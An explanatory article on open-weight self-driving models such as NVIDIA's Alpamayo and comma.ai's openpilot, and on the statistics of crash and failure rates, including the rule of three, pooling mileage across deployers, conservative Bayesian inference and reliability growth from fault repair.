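# Open-weight models and failure rates in self-driving cars and other safety-critical systems

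## Shared driving models and what counts as a failure

Fully and partly self-driving cars rely on machine-learning models to turn camera images and other sensor data into steering, acceleration and braking. Most developers keep these models private, but a few publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run, even if its training data and code are private. A closed model's weights stay with its developer or are shared with customers only under contract. The supply of open-weight driving models grew considerably in 2026. The chipmaker NVIDIA opened its Alpamayo family of models to commercial use in August, and by December NVIDIA (2026) was explaining how to use Alpamayo for robot navigation too.

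It is unclear whether such sharing makes safety-critical machines fail less often or more often. A small company that wants to build a self-driving delivery van could download NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the largest Alpamayo model. According to its model card, it learned from roughly 115,000 hours of multi-camera driving video, which a single vehicle recording day and night would need thirteen years to collect. With this model, the van will probably recognise more of what is on the road than it would with anything the company could train alone. But if the model tends to overlook some rare sight, such as a person lying in the road, the van will have the same flaw, and so may the trucks, taxis and robots of every other company that started from the same weights. This is a shared fault, meaning a flaw present in many deployments because they use the same model or descend from it.

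No study found so far directly compares the road crash rates of vehicles that use open-weight models with those of vehicles that use closed models. The available evidence concerns individual mechanisms, and much of it comes from simulation.

### The parts of a driving system

Suppose a camera at the front of a car takes a picture of a street where a child is standing between two parked vans. The first task is perception, in which a model turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), from the Qwen Team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a published driving model whose perception part locates objects in three dimensions, estimates which blocks of space are occupied, and draws a map of the road as seen from above. It does this by calculating where each block of space would appear in each camera's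 picture, which requires the position and angle of every camera. A model with good weights can therefore still put the child in the wrong place if a camera is badly calibrated.

The car next predicts whether the child will stay put or step out. In the planning step, it then chooses its own path and speed. Below, "control model" means any model that chooses a machine's path, speed or other action, including a planning model. An Alpamayo plan consists of 64 points, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet from August 2026. Internally, the model represents the plan as a series of accelerations and curvatures, which keeps the path physically possible for a vehicle to follow.

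Actuation turns the driving plan into movement. In openpilot, a driver-assistance system published by comma.ai, software translates the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands and sends them over the car's CAN network, the wiring that carries messages between its electronic units.

A well-designed system also has checks that do not depend on the model. In openpilot, separate code compares values with fixed thresholds. Comma.ai's engineers test this code partly by planting errors in it and confirming that the tests catch them, according to the company's release post *openpilot 0.11*. NVIDIA's own in-car software is more elaborate, pairing an end-to-end AI system with a second, safety-certified perception and planning system. Both propose a path at the same time, and an arbiter picks the safer and more comfortable one within a mathematically defined outer limit, as the software contractor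 Spyrosoft explains in *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*.

The boundaries between these parts have become less clear. A vision-language-action model such as Alpamayo takes in images and text and outputs a path, often with a written explanation, so one set of weights handles perception, prediction and planning. NVIDIA argues that the explanations help engineers diagnose whether a failure began in perception, in reasoning or in the choice of action. They may, if they match what the model computed. NVIDIA trains for this consistency and reports that reinforcement learning (training by reward) raised it by 37% in the first Alpamayo model, which also shows that consistency is not automatic. Similarly, openpilot draws lane lines and road edges on the driver's screen, but its current driving model does not use them to steer, so a correct picture on the display is weak evidence that the steering is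 correct.

A publisher (the organisation that releases a model's weights) can share the trained parts of this chain and the code for actuation and checks. Each deployer (the company or person who builds the model into a working machine and puts it to use) has to supply well-mounted cameras, good brakes and a test programme for the particular vehicle. Even a perfect comparison of two models would therefore explain only part of the difference between two vehicles.

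### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Engineers and regulators sort driving systems by who has to watch the road. At Level 2, which includes openpilot, the car assists the driver by steering and controlling its speed, but a person must supervise at all times. Level 3 lets drivers take their eyes off the road under certain conditions, as long as they take over when the system asks. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reports in *Volvo tăng tốc trong cuộc đua xe tự lái* that Volvo is preparing such a system with NVIDIA software. At Level 4 the car does all the driving within a defined area, with nobody at the wheel. NVIDIA also uses the industry term "Level 2++" for advanced assistance in which the driver remains responsible.

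When a driver supervises the model, its errors usually lead to a crash only if the driver misses them too. The same weights can therefore have a low crash rate with an attentive driver and a much higher one with no driver. People who trust a system also tend to stop paying attention to it, which is why openpilot has a driver-monitoring system. A crash rate for driver assistance measures the model and the driver together, so it does not apply to driverless use.

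### Degrees of openness

"Open" can refer to several things that a publisher may release separately. With the weights, a deployer can run the model, test it on their own footage and train it further. Source code lets others see how the surrounding software works and correct it. Training data show which situations the model has encountered and, more usefully for safety, which ones it has not. With a training recipe, the data and enough computing power, outsiders can rebuild the model with a correction. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* provides a fair amount of what they would need to do this. The paper describes four training stages in detail, and the model's planning data come from public driving datasets.

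Alpamayo is open in some of these respects and closed in others. The family includes two models of 10 billion parameters, Alpamayo 1 Nano and 1.5 Nano, and one of 34 billion, Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA first released the smaller ones for research and development. In August 2026 it placed the whole family under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive Linux Foundation licence that allows companies to alter the models, use them in commercial products and pass them on. Anyone who redistributes them must include the licence and the notices of origin, and the licence has a termination clause for patent and copyright litigation. The fact sheet mentions no duty to report crashes or faults to NVIDIA.

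NVIDIA's source code carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence, but the 115,000 hours of training video remain private. The public can obtain a separate dataset of about 1,700 hours. NVIDIA can revoke the licence for that dataset, which expires twelve months after the first download and covers only internal development with NVIDIA technology. An outside engineer can test Alpamayo at will but cannot find out how often, say, a level crossing in snow appeared in its training.

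Alpamayo 2 Super needs more memory than NVIDIA's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, provides. NVIDIA measured the model's peak memory use at about 76 gigabytes in a seven-camera configuration, and Thor has 64. NVIDIA therefore presents the model as a teacher for distillation, in which a carmaker runs the large model in a data centre and trains a much smaller one to imitate it. This also suits NVIDIA commercially because, as The Next Web observes in *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud*, the company gives away the model and sells the chips for which developers tune the smaller versions.

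This changed in November 2026 with Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model that runs on Thor itself. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera image to planned path, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about five metres. The August licence announcement predates this model, so deployers need to check the terms attached to the Edge weights. More important for shared faults, firms may now install the same weights unaltered. When each firm distilled its own small model, their vehicles ran different models derived from Alpamayo, presumably with somewhat different errors.

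### Who uses the published models

By August 2026 the Alpamayo models had been downloaded more than 600,000 times, but Marco Pavone, NVIDIA's director of autonomous vehicle research, has cautioned against treating downloads or experiments as confirmed production use. That month, NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

The announced projects are mostly at an early stage. The Swedish freight company Einride (2026) will distil Alpamayo with data from its own trucks and run it in "shadow mode", in which the model operates live without controlling the vehicle. Engineers will compare its output with the existing planner and human drivers. Einride plans to follow this with a live road evaluation in the second half of 2027, and its own safety architecture will keep full authority over the truck. A robotaxi fleet that draws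 on the open models is due to start in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027, according to GamesBeat's *Four major car makers adopt Nvidia Drive Hyperion for high-automation self-driving cars*.

NVIDIA uses the name "Alpamayo" both for its open-weight model and, as "Alpamayo Stack", for the complete driving software it offers to carmakers. Tiền Phong describes the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first car with the Alpamayo platform, which may mean that it contains software NVIDIA supplied under contract. On the definition used here, that would be a closed deployment, even if the software closely resembles the public weights. Anyone comparing crash rates will have to establish which of the two a given car contains.

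openpilot is a very different case. It keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and it works on more than 325 car models. Owners buy a small device from comma.ai and connect it to their own car, so the deployer is usually a private individual. comma.ai publishes the code and the trained driving model together, under the permissive MIT licence. The training process for version 0.11 had two steps. comma.ai first trained a simulator of 2 billion parameters on 2.5 million minutes of video from its users' cars, and then trained a small driving model inside that simulator. The company has published driving data as well, including 100,000 minutes of video in compressed form, equal to about 4% of that amount. On the extent of use, the blogger kvynlim gives a figure of more than 20,000 users and 300 million miles in *comma.ai openpilot*. This is a secondary source, but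 the order of magnitude is plausible.

Autoware and Apollo are older, and each is more a set of software for a whole vehicle than a single model. Researchers at Nagoya University released Autoware in 2015, and the non-profit Autoware Foundation now maintains it. The Chinese technology company Baidu launched Apollo in 2017. Both use the Apache 2.0 licence and have separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. The trained weights are mainly in the perception modules, while engineers wrote much of the planning code by hand. A deployer can therefore inspect the planning rules line by line, which is impossible with Alpamayo. The best-known user of Autoware is the Japanese company Tier IV, which builds self-driving shuttle buses with it. Baidu runs a large robotaxi service, Apollo Go, but those taxis may not run the public Apollo code, so it would be a mistake to credit their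 safety record to an open model.

Three companies with closed models serve as comparisons. Waymo operates driverless taxis and keeps its driving model private, but it publishes some data, and *Qwen-Drive-1.0* tests its planner on a Waymo benchmark. Tesla sends its driving software only to its own cars. The current product, called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*, requires the driver to supervise it. Mobileye sells perception software with its chips to many carmakers, so a fault in its closed product can also reach many brands at once. Software can therefore be widely shared without being open. With an open model, outsiders can also examine and alter it, and the publisher may not know who is using it.

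### Failure, exposure and failure rate

A failure is an event that the person counting has defined beforehand: an injury crash, for instance, or a collision in a simulator that the scoring rules attribute to the tested vehicle (an at-fault collision). Exposure is the amount of use over which the failures are counted, in miles, hours or, for a medical device, patient-days. The failure rate is one divided by the other:

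failure rate = number of failures ÷ exposure

A fleet with 12 injury crashes in 4 million miles has a rate of 3 per million miles.

A failure rate can mislead through either the failures or the miles it counts. On an earlier count, openpilot users had driven 100 million miles with the device in the car, and the system had done the driving for 56% of them. If 56 crashes (an invented number) had occurred while it was in control, the rate would be 1 crash per million miles that openpilot drove. Dividing by all miles instead would give 0.56 and make the system look almost twice as safe. The kind of road matters too, since motorways and city streets present very different hazards.

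The numerator of the failure rate depends on whether it counts errors by the model or failures of the vehicle, since a model error doesn't always make the vehicle fail. The perception model may miss the child between the vans in one image and find it in the next, with no consequence. It may also miss the child in every image while an independent check stops the car. If that check catches most such errors, a model that makes half as many will prevent far fewer than half of the crashes. False detections can also cause crashes, such as when a car brakes hard for a shadow and is hit from behind.

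Many published scores for driving models are not failure rates in this sense. One common measure is the average distance between the path a human driver took and the closest of six paths proposed by the model. By this measure, Alpamayo 2 Super scores 0.911 metres and the much smaller Alpamayo 1.5 Nano scores 0.916, a difference of half a centimetre. The *Qwen-Drive-1.0* paper points out that the recorded path is only one of several acceptable ones, so this type of measure can penalise safe driving.

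Closed-loop simulation, in which the model's actions change what it sees next, is closer to real driving. NVIDIA reports that the first Alpamayo model had 35% fewer close encounters in such a simulation than a version that produced a path without reasoning. This is a failure rate for a defined event, although it comes from a simulator and from the model's publisher. The evidence of improvement between later generations is weaker. On NVIDIA's own closed-loop score, where higher is better, 1.5 Nano reaches 1.37 ± 0.10 and 2 Super reaches 1.50 ± 0.13, and these ranges overlap.

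### Three separate questions

The claim that open-weight models make driving "safer" can mean three things. It can mean that a given system fails less often when its maker replaces the old model with the shared one and keeps the car, sensors and roads the same. It can mean that the average system on the road, weighted by miles driven, fails less often. Or it can mean that fewer people get hurt in total, which depends on the failure rates and on how many miles each kind of vehicle drives.

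The answers can differ. Suppose expensive deployments have many more sensors, much stronger computers and far more testing than cheap ones. Suppose also that a shared model improves both and, because it is free to download, also brings many new cheap vehicles onto the road.

| Invented figures | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive, before | 90 | 1.0 | 90 |
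| Cheap, before | 10 | 4.0 | 40 |
| All, before | 100 | 1.3 | 130 |
| Expensive, after | 90 | 0.9 | 81 |
| Cheap, after | 60 | 3.0 | 180 |
| All, after | 150 | 1.74 | 261 |

Each kind of vehicle has become safer, the cheap kind by a quarter. But the average rate has risen from 1.3 to 1.74 and the number of injury crashes has doubled. The average rose because cheap vehicles now account for 40% of the miles, up from 10%.

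Whether more people are hurt overall still depends on what the 50 million additional miles replaced. If they are new trips, all 131 additional crashes are added harm. If people would otherwise have driven those miles themselves, the shared model also prevented the crashes they would have had. Total harm is unchanged if human drivers have 131 ÷ 50, or about 2.6, injury crashes per million miles. If their rate is higher, the shared model has reduced total harm even though the average automated vehicle has become more dangerous.

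## Measuring a failure rate across many users of one model

The table above uses invented crash rates. Real rates are hard to measure because serious crashes are rare, and a small fleet can drive for years before its owner learns how dangerous it is. Companies that share a model could learn this sooner by counting one another's miles as evidence, if their vehicles are similar enough.

### The rule of three

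Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability F of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of F that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When F is small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

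F ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n miles with no failures is about 3/n. A van that has driven 3 million miles without an injury crash could still have a rate of 1 injury crash per million miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the same calculation to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough for the same comparison.

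The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Measuring a death rate takes even more driving than showing that it lies below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate a rate near the human one to within 20%.

### Adding up the miles of several deployers

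If ten deployers have each driven 27.5 million miles without a death, each can claim from its own record only that its rate is below about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. If all ten run the same system in the same way, they have a combined 275 million miles without a death and can all claim to match human drivers. Ten fleets of the size Kalra and Paddock imagined would drive that far in 15 months. For a small company, pooling records this way may be the only way to get useful road evidence about deaths.

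Pooling doesn't require open weights. Mobileye could add up its customers' miles, and a supplier can use contracts to require customers to report their crashes. With an open model, reporting may be voluntary. If users with clean records publish them and others don't, the model will look safer than it is. A single missing report can matter a great deal. With no deaths in 275 million miles, the upper bound is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, but with one death it rises to 1.7.

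The harder condition to meet is that the vehicles must be alike. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who notes that the RAND argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". For a shared driving model, this means the same weights, sensors, roads and supervision. A deployer who shrinks the model to fit a cheaper computer changes the weights, and one who leaves out two cameras gives the model less input. Miles driven on motorways are weak evidence of how often the model fails on city streets, and miles driven with an attentive driver are weak evidence of how often it fails without one.

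If deployers have different failure rates, the pooled rate is still a correct average, but it may not match any deployer's own rate. For example, if nine deployers together drive 90 million miles with 1 injury crash per million miles each, and a tenth drives 10 million miles with 5 per million, the pooled rate is 1.4 per million.

pooled rate = (90 × 1 + 10 × 5) ÷ 100 = 1.4 crashes per million miles

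The pooled rate is 1.4 times the rate of the nine good deployers and less than a third of the bad deployer's. The bad deployer drives a tenth of the miles but has more than a third of the crashes. If human drivers on the same roads have 3 injury crashes per million miles, the pool looks more than twice as safe as they are, even though the bad deployer is considerably more dangerous than they are.

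Anyone with separate counts for each deployer would quickly notice 50 injury crashes in 10 million miles. A high death rate is harder to notice. Say the tenth deployer has five times the human death rate and drives 27.5 million miles. On average it would have 1.5 deaths, but there is a 22% chance it has none. If the other nine also have no deaths, all ten will claim to match human drivers, and even separate counts will not identify the bad one.

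Deployers who want to pool their evidence therefore need to share much more than totals. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either allows the planned path or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish between them. The paper shows mathematically that such coarse data can make unreliable software look acceptable, even when the analyst tries to be cautious. Its model log records the software version and setting for each decision, such as a dry city street by day at a certain speed. Deciding whether an intervention was necessary takes further work, because braking changes what happens next, so someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise.

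### Carrying evidence from one deployer to another

Two deployments are rarely identical, so a company has to decide how much to rely on another company's record. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that changing one line of planning code resets the mileage count to zero, because the new line may have introduced a new failure. All three worked for Mobileye and were proposing a formal safety model as an alternative to mileage, so they had reason to stress the weaknesses of mileage. Still, their objection is sound if mileage is the only evidence.

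Conservative Bayesian inference allows a company to count part of the old record. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and other reliability researchers developed it for conventional safety-critical systems, such as those that shut down nuclear reactors. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a full description of how probable each failure rate seemed before testing, and updates it with the test results. When a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify. The conservative version needs only a belief that engineers can defend, such as 90% confidence that the design meets its target. It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those consistent with that belief.

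Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any road test, that their car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The least favourable way to spend the other 10% is on a car that only just fails to match a human, since this is the hardest kind of bad car to tell from a good one. Over 69 million miles, the bad car has a 47% chance of causing no deaths, and the good car has a 99% chance. After a clean record of that length, confidence in the good car is

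(0.9 × 0.99) ÷ (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95

So 69 million clean miles are enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. The 95% here is the probability that the car is safe enough, given the engineers' beliefs, whereas RAND's 95% only means that a car less safe than a human driver would have had less than a 5% chance of driving 275 million clean miles.

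The saving depends on the initial belief. With an initial confidence of 10% instead of 90%, the car needs 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that engineers base their confidence partly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because these can work without machine learning and engineers can verify them by established methods. To gain this confidence, a company that downloads a set of weights still has to build or adopt such a subsystem and verify it on its own vehicle.

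The paper also covers a car that moves from city A to city B, and software that is updated from version A to version B. The same mathematics would apply to two deployers of a shared model. Suppose deployer A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and its engineers started with the 90% confidence described above. Deployer B wants 95% confidence that its own vehicles are as safe as human drivers. The number of miles B must add without a death depends on how confident it is that its vehicles are no worse than A's.

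| B's confidence that it is no worse than A | Further clean miles B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires B to drive 19 million miles, and a doubt of 20% requires more than twice the miles A had to drive. B can need more miles than A, even with A's record to help, because the case for A started from 90% confidence in its design, while the case for B starts only from the belief that it compares well with A. Also, only B's own miles can rule out the possibility that A is excellent and B is poor.

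A carmaker that installs unaltered weights in a similar car with the same cameras might defend 99%. A start-up that compresses the model and halves the number of cameras could hardly defend 80%, and should probably base its argument on its own safety subsystem and tests instead. Borrowed mileage is therefore most useful to deployers whose vehicles closely resemble the well-tested ones, and cheap vehicles usually differ from those.

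Even with such help, a company has to put vehicles on the road before it has strong evidence that they are safe. Peter Bishop and colleagues call the usual practice "confidence bootstrapping". The company starts with a small fleet, to limit the harm if its initial belief in the vehicles' safety is wrong, and enlarges the fleet as it accumulates miles without failures. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop's group considers this inevitable and offers a conservative Bayesian method for limiting the risk at each stage. The method assumes that someone controls the size of the fleet. With an open model, fifty companies may each start with only twenty vehicles, which puts a thousand on the road while uncertainty about their shared model is greatest.

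### What Waymo's fleet can show

Waymo has few of these difficulties. It controls the weights, the sensors and the area of operation, and it knows how far its cars have driven. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas.

| | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
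|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |

Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% overall reduction in March, when the analysis covered about 170 million miles. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the latest reduction is 95%, with about 3 crashes compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark. The count is small, but the true reduction probably lies between 85% and 99% if the benchmark is exact.

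The human benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix, so a comparison that ignores where the cars drive can be very misleading. Waymo therefore also adjusts for the parts of each city that its cars use most. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up almost half of the injury crashes its cars still have.

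Waymo adjusts the injury benchmark by assuming that 32% of human crashes are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo's cars also have 82% fewer crashes with airbag deployments, a comparison it does not adjust for underreporting. The choice of unit can distort results even more. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because most human crashes involve more than one vehicle. Americans have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so deployers who pooled their data and confused the two could be wrong by a factor of almost two.

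Waymo's record excludes freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the figures do not show whether Waymo's system is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo considers its 271 million miles too few for a separate comparison of fatal crashes, although the total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. That figure would be enough only if there were no deaths, and only for a comparison with the national average.

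The record also combines many software and hardware releases. Most of these miles would not count as evidence about the current version by the strict standard of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. They are better evidence about Waymo's overall process for developing, testing and operating cars, including the remote staff who advise the cars in confusing situations. The record does not show how the same weights would perform in someone else's vehicle.

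### openpilot's miles and missing crashes

openpilot is the nearest open counterpart. Thousands of people run the same published model on comma.ai's own devices, so the computer and the cameras are largely the same even though the cars are not. If the figure of 300 million miles from kvynlim is right, these people have driven slightly further than Waymo's fleet. But comma.ai's published usage figures do not include crashes, and no public count has come to light that would turn the mileage into a crash rate.

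In the United States, such a count would most likely come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01*, in its April 2025 version, names comma.ai among the companies that must report crashes. A company must report a crash involving driver assistance if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. But the company has to report only the crashes it hears about. On its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that makers of driver assistance often learn of a crash only if the owner tells them, and owners have no duty to report. Crashes could therefore have happened even if comma.ai reported none.

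NHTSA does not require companies to disclose their mileage, so its crash data alone cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. comma.ai's published data have a similar problem because they cover distance driven but not crashes. NHTSA's first summary, *Summary Report* (2022), counted 392 driver-assistance crashes from 12 companies by May 2022 and cautioned that it had not adjusted the numbers for distance driven. Companies whose cars automatically transmit crash data may also report more crashes because they detect more.

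If openpilot was steering for 56% of 300 million miles, it steered for 168 million miles. Even with no deaths in that distance, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, so the record could not rule out a rate above the American average. These are also comparatively easy miles. comma.ai's blog post *Refactoring for Growth* gives openpilot's share as 54% of the distance but only 29% of the time, so cars must have been going almost three times as fast, on average, when the system was on as when it was off. Most of that driving was presumably on motorways and other fast roads, which have few pedestrians and junctions. A fair human benchmark would have to come from the same roads.

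The model also keeps changing. kvynlim lists releases in October and December 2025 and March 2026, each with changes to the training simulator. Anyone measuring the crash rate of a single version would have only a few months of driving data.

### Supervised and simulated miles

A simple formula shows how much of a supervised crash rate is due to the driver:

supervised crash rate = rate of dangerous errors × share that the driver misses

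Suppose a model makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of these errors. The model will have 1 crash per million miles with those drivers, and 100 with nobody in the driver's seat. A second model that makes a tenth as many errors could have the same supervised crash rate if its drivers pay less attention because errors are rare, and so catch only 90% of them. Supervised crash rates can therefore fail to show which of two models is better.

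Some developers instead count disengagements, moments when a safety driver takes over from the car. These are much more frequent than crashes, so they are easier to measure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a company can keep the number low by testing on quiet roads, and that the link between near-accidents and accidents probably does not hold in the rare, difficult cases that matter most. Zhao and colleagues accept forecasts of disengagements for planning but not as a basis for safety claims.

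Simulators remove the danger and supply as many miles as a developer can pay for, but developers usually measure the share of test scenarios that end in a collision, not collisions per mile. They also often choose scenarios for their difficulty. Converting this share to a road rate requires knowing how often each situation occurs on the road. If a model hits the pedestrian in 1% of simulated cases where someone steps into the road, and this happens once every 10,000 miles, the road rate is 1 such collision per million miles. If it happens once every 1,000 miles, the rate is 10 per million miles.

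The simulated 1% may be wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can predict one driving model's crash rate accurately and still fail with the next. The new model may, very rarely, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash, and the simulated drivers may not react as real ones would. The same problem arises when a deployer retrains a shared model or puts it into a different vehicle, because the publisher checked the simulator only against the original model.

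## Finding and repairing faults in a published model

Deployers who pool their mileage data learn how often a shared model fails. They can also reduce its failures if someone corrects each fault that one of them finds and shares the correction with the rest. Programmers have long made the same argument for open-source software, that many users find many faults and anyone who can read the code can propose a repair.

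### Why more testers should mean fewer faults

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, calculated how quickly failures should decline when engineers repair every fault that shows itself. Suppose a driving program contains a fault that causes λ failures per mile on average. The probability that it has caused no failure after t miles is e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is

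λ × e^(−λt)

Faults that cause frequent failures contribute little, because someone has almost certainly found them by then. Very rare faults also contribute little, because they hardly ever cause a failure. The worst case lies in between, at λ = 1/t, where the fault contributes 1/(e × t). A program that started with N faults therefore has

failure rate after t miles ≤ N ÷ (e × t)

where e is about 2.718. To use this bound, engineers need only a rough idea of how many faults there were at the start. They do not need to know how often each one causes a failure.

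Suppose a program starts with 100 faults. Its failure rate is at most 37 per million miles after 1 million miles of driving, and at most 0.74 after 50 million. If fifty companies each drive a different program for 1 million miles, the limit for each is 37 failures per million miles. If they all drive the same program and share every repair, the limit for all of them falls to 0.74. The supplier of a closed model could achieve the same with reports from its customers, but users of an open model can also look for the cause of a failure themselves.

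For most realistic software, Bishop and Bloomfield expect the true failure rate to be lower than the bound, but by less than a factor of ten. They compared the bound with field data, including records from the Tropico-R telephone switching system. After long use, its failures became more frequent again, probably because engineers were installing the equipment at new sites, where a different configuration or pattern of use activated faults that had never appeared at the older sites. A company that puts a shared driving model into a new kind of vehicle should expect a similar rise in failures.

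### Reporting, repair and new faults

The bound holds only if users report failures, engineers fix the faults that caused them, and the fixes do not introduce new faults.

If poor reporting means that a fault has to cause d failures before anyone corrects it, the bound becomes d times as high. Where reporting is voluntary, fifty deployers might report only one failure in fifty. Their bound would then be 37 again, the same as for a single deployer who follows up every failure.

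A report also has to lead engineers to the right fault. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), which describes a method for turning known driving failures into tests, points out that two collisions that look alike can come from different interactions between vehicles. A test of a repair therefore has to recreate the circumstances that caused the original failure, because a similar crash may have nothing to do with the repaired fault.

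In Bishop and Bloomfield's model, bad corrections do only temporary harm, because users will in time find the new fault as they found the old one. But Bishop and Bloomfield assume that a correction leaves the other faults unchanged. This is often reasonable for ordinary code, where an engineer can change a few lines without affecting most of the program. It is less reasonable for a neural network, because retraining it on pictures of snowy level crossings changes many weights at once, and the same weights may help it to recognise pedestrians.

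If retraining can alter any of the model's behaviour, t resets to zero with each retrained release, and openpilot's t would never grow very large. Sharing still helps, because fifty deployers together cover fifty times as much distance between releases as one would, but only if all of them install each release.

Some evidence suggests that repairs cause new faults. The review *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) cites a finding by Islam and colleagues that developers who repair neural networks may introduce new bugs and vulnerabilities to attack. Updates to conventional driving software can also make it worse. In simulated tests for *LawBreaker* (2022), version 6.0 of Apollo drove more aggressively than version 5.0 and broke more traffic laws.

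It is also unclear what N means for a neural network. Its errors may come from an endless supply of unusual situations, each very rare, more than from 100 separate faults. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of infinitely many infinitely small faults, in which testing and correction leave the failure rate unchanged. Unlike ordinary repair, retraining a model on one snowy level crossing will probably improve how it handles others. Whether this benefit outweighs the damage retraining does elsewhere has to be measured for each model.

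### A search for failures in openpilot

By 2019 comma.ai's openpilot had driven more than 10 million miles in about 4,500 cars, but nobody had published rigorous statistics on its safety. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), who had no affiliation with the company, report what they describe as the first independent evaluation in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They adapted the public code to run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and tested openpilot on a one-kilometre stretch of motorway with five other vehicles. Each run lasted at most ten seconds, with weather, starting positions and driving styles drawn from a model of ordinary traffic.

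Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare failures, so the researchers ran a batch, discarded the safest runs, replaced them with variations on the more dangerous ones, and repeated this until they reached near-collisions. This splits one tiny probability into several larger ones that are easier to estimate. For example, an event that happens once in 10,000 runs might take four rounds, with one run in ten crossing the next danger threshold in each round. The full method, which also learned to generate further failures from those it had found, needed about a hundredth as many simulations as random sampling would have.

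The researchers counted a failure whenever openpilot hit something or came within 0.1 seconds of doing so. This happened in about one run in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles. The figure is closer to a rate of dangerous errors than to a crash rate, since the simulation did not include openpilot's driver monitoring. The simulation also left out the radar that most openpilot cars used at the time, which might have prevented some of the crashes. The figure applies to a version that comma.ai replaced long ago.

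The failures fell into four groups, which differed mainly in the weather (direct sun or rain) and in how fast the vehicles were closing on one another. One crash resulted from how the planning part used the perception part's output, although the vision system had at first seemed to be at fault in all the failures. Low sun was shining into the camera, and the perception part correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead. The planning part calculated a path that was safe for the average estimate of that position, but the glare had shifted the estimate far forward, and the planner did not allow enough for the uncertainty. As a result, openpilot accelerated into the other car. Testing either part alone would not have revealed this fault.

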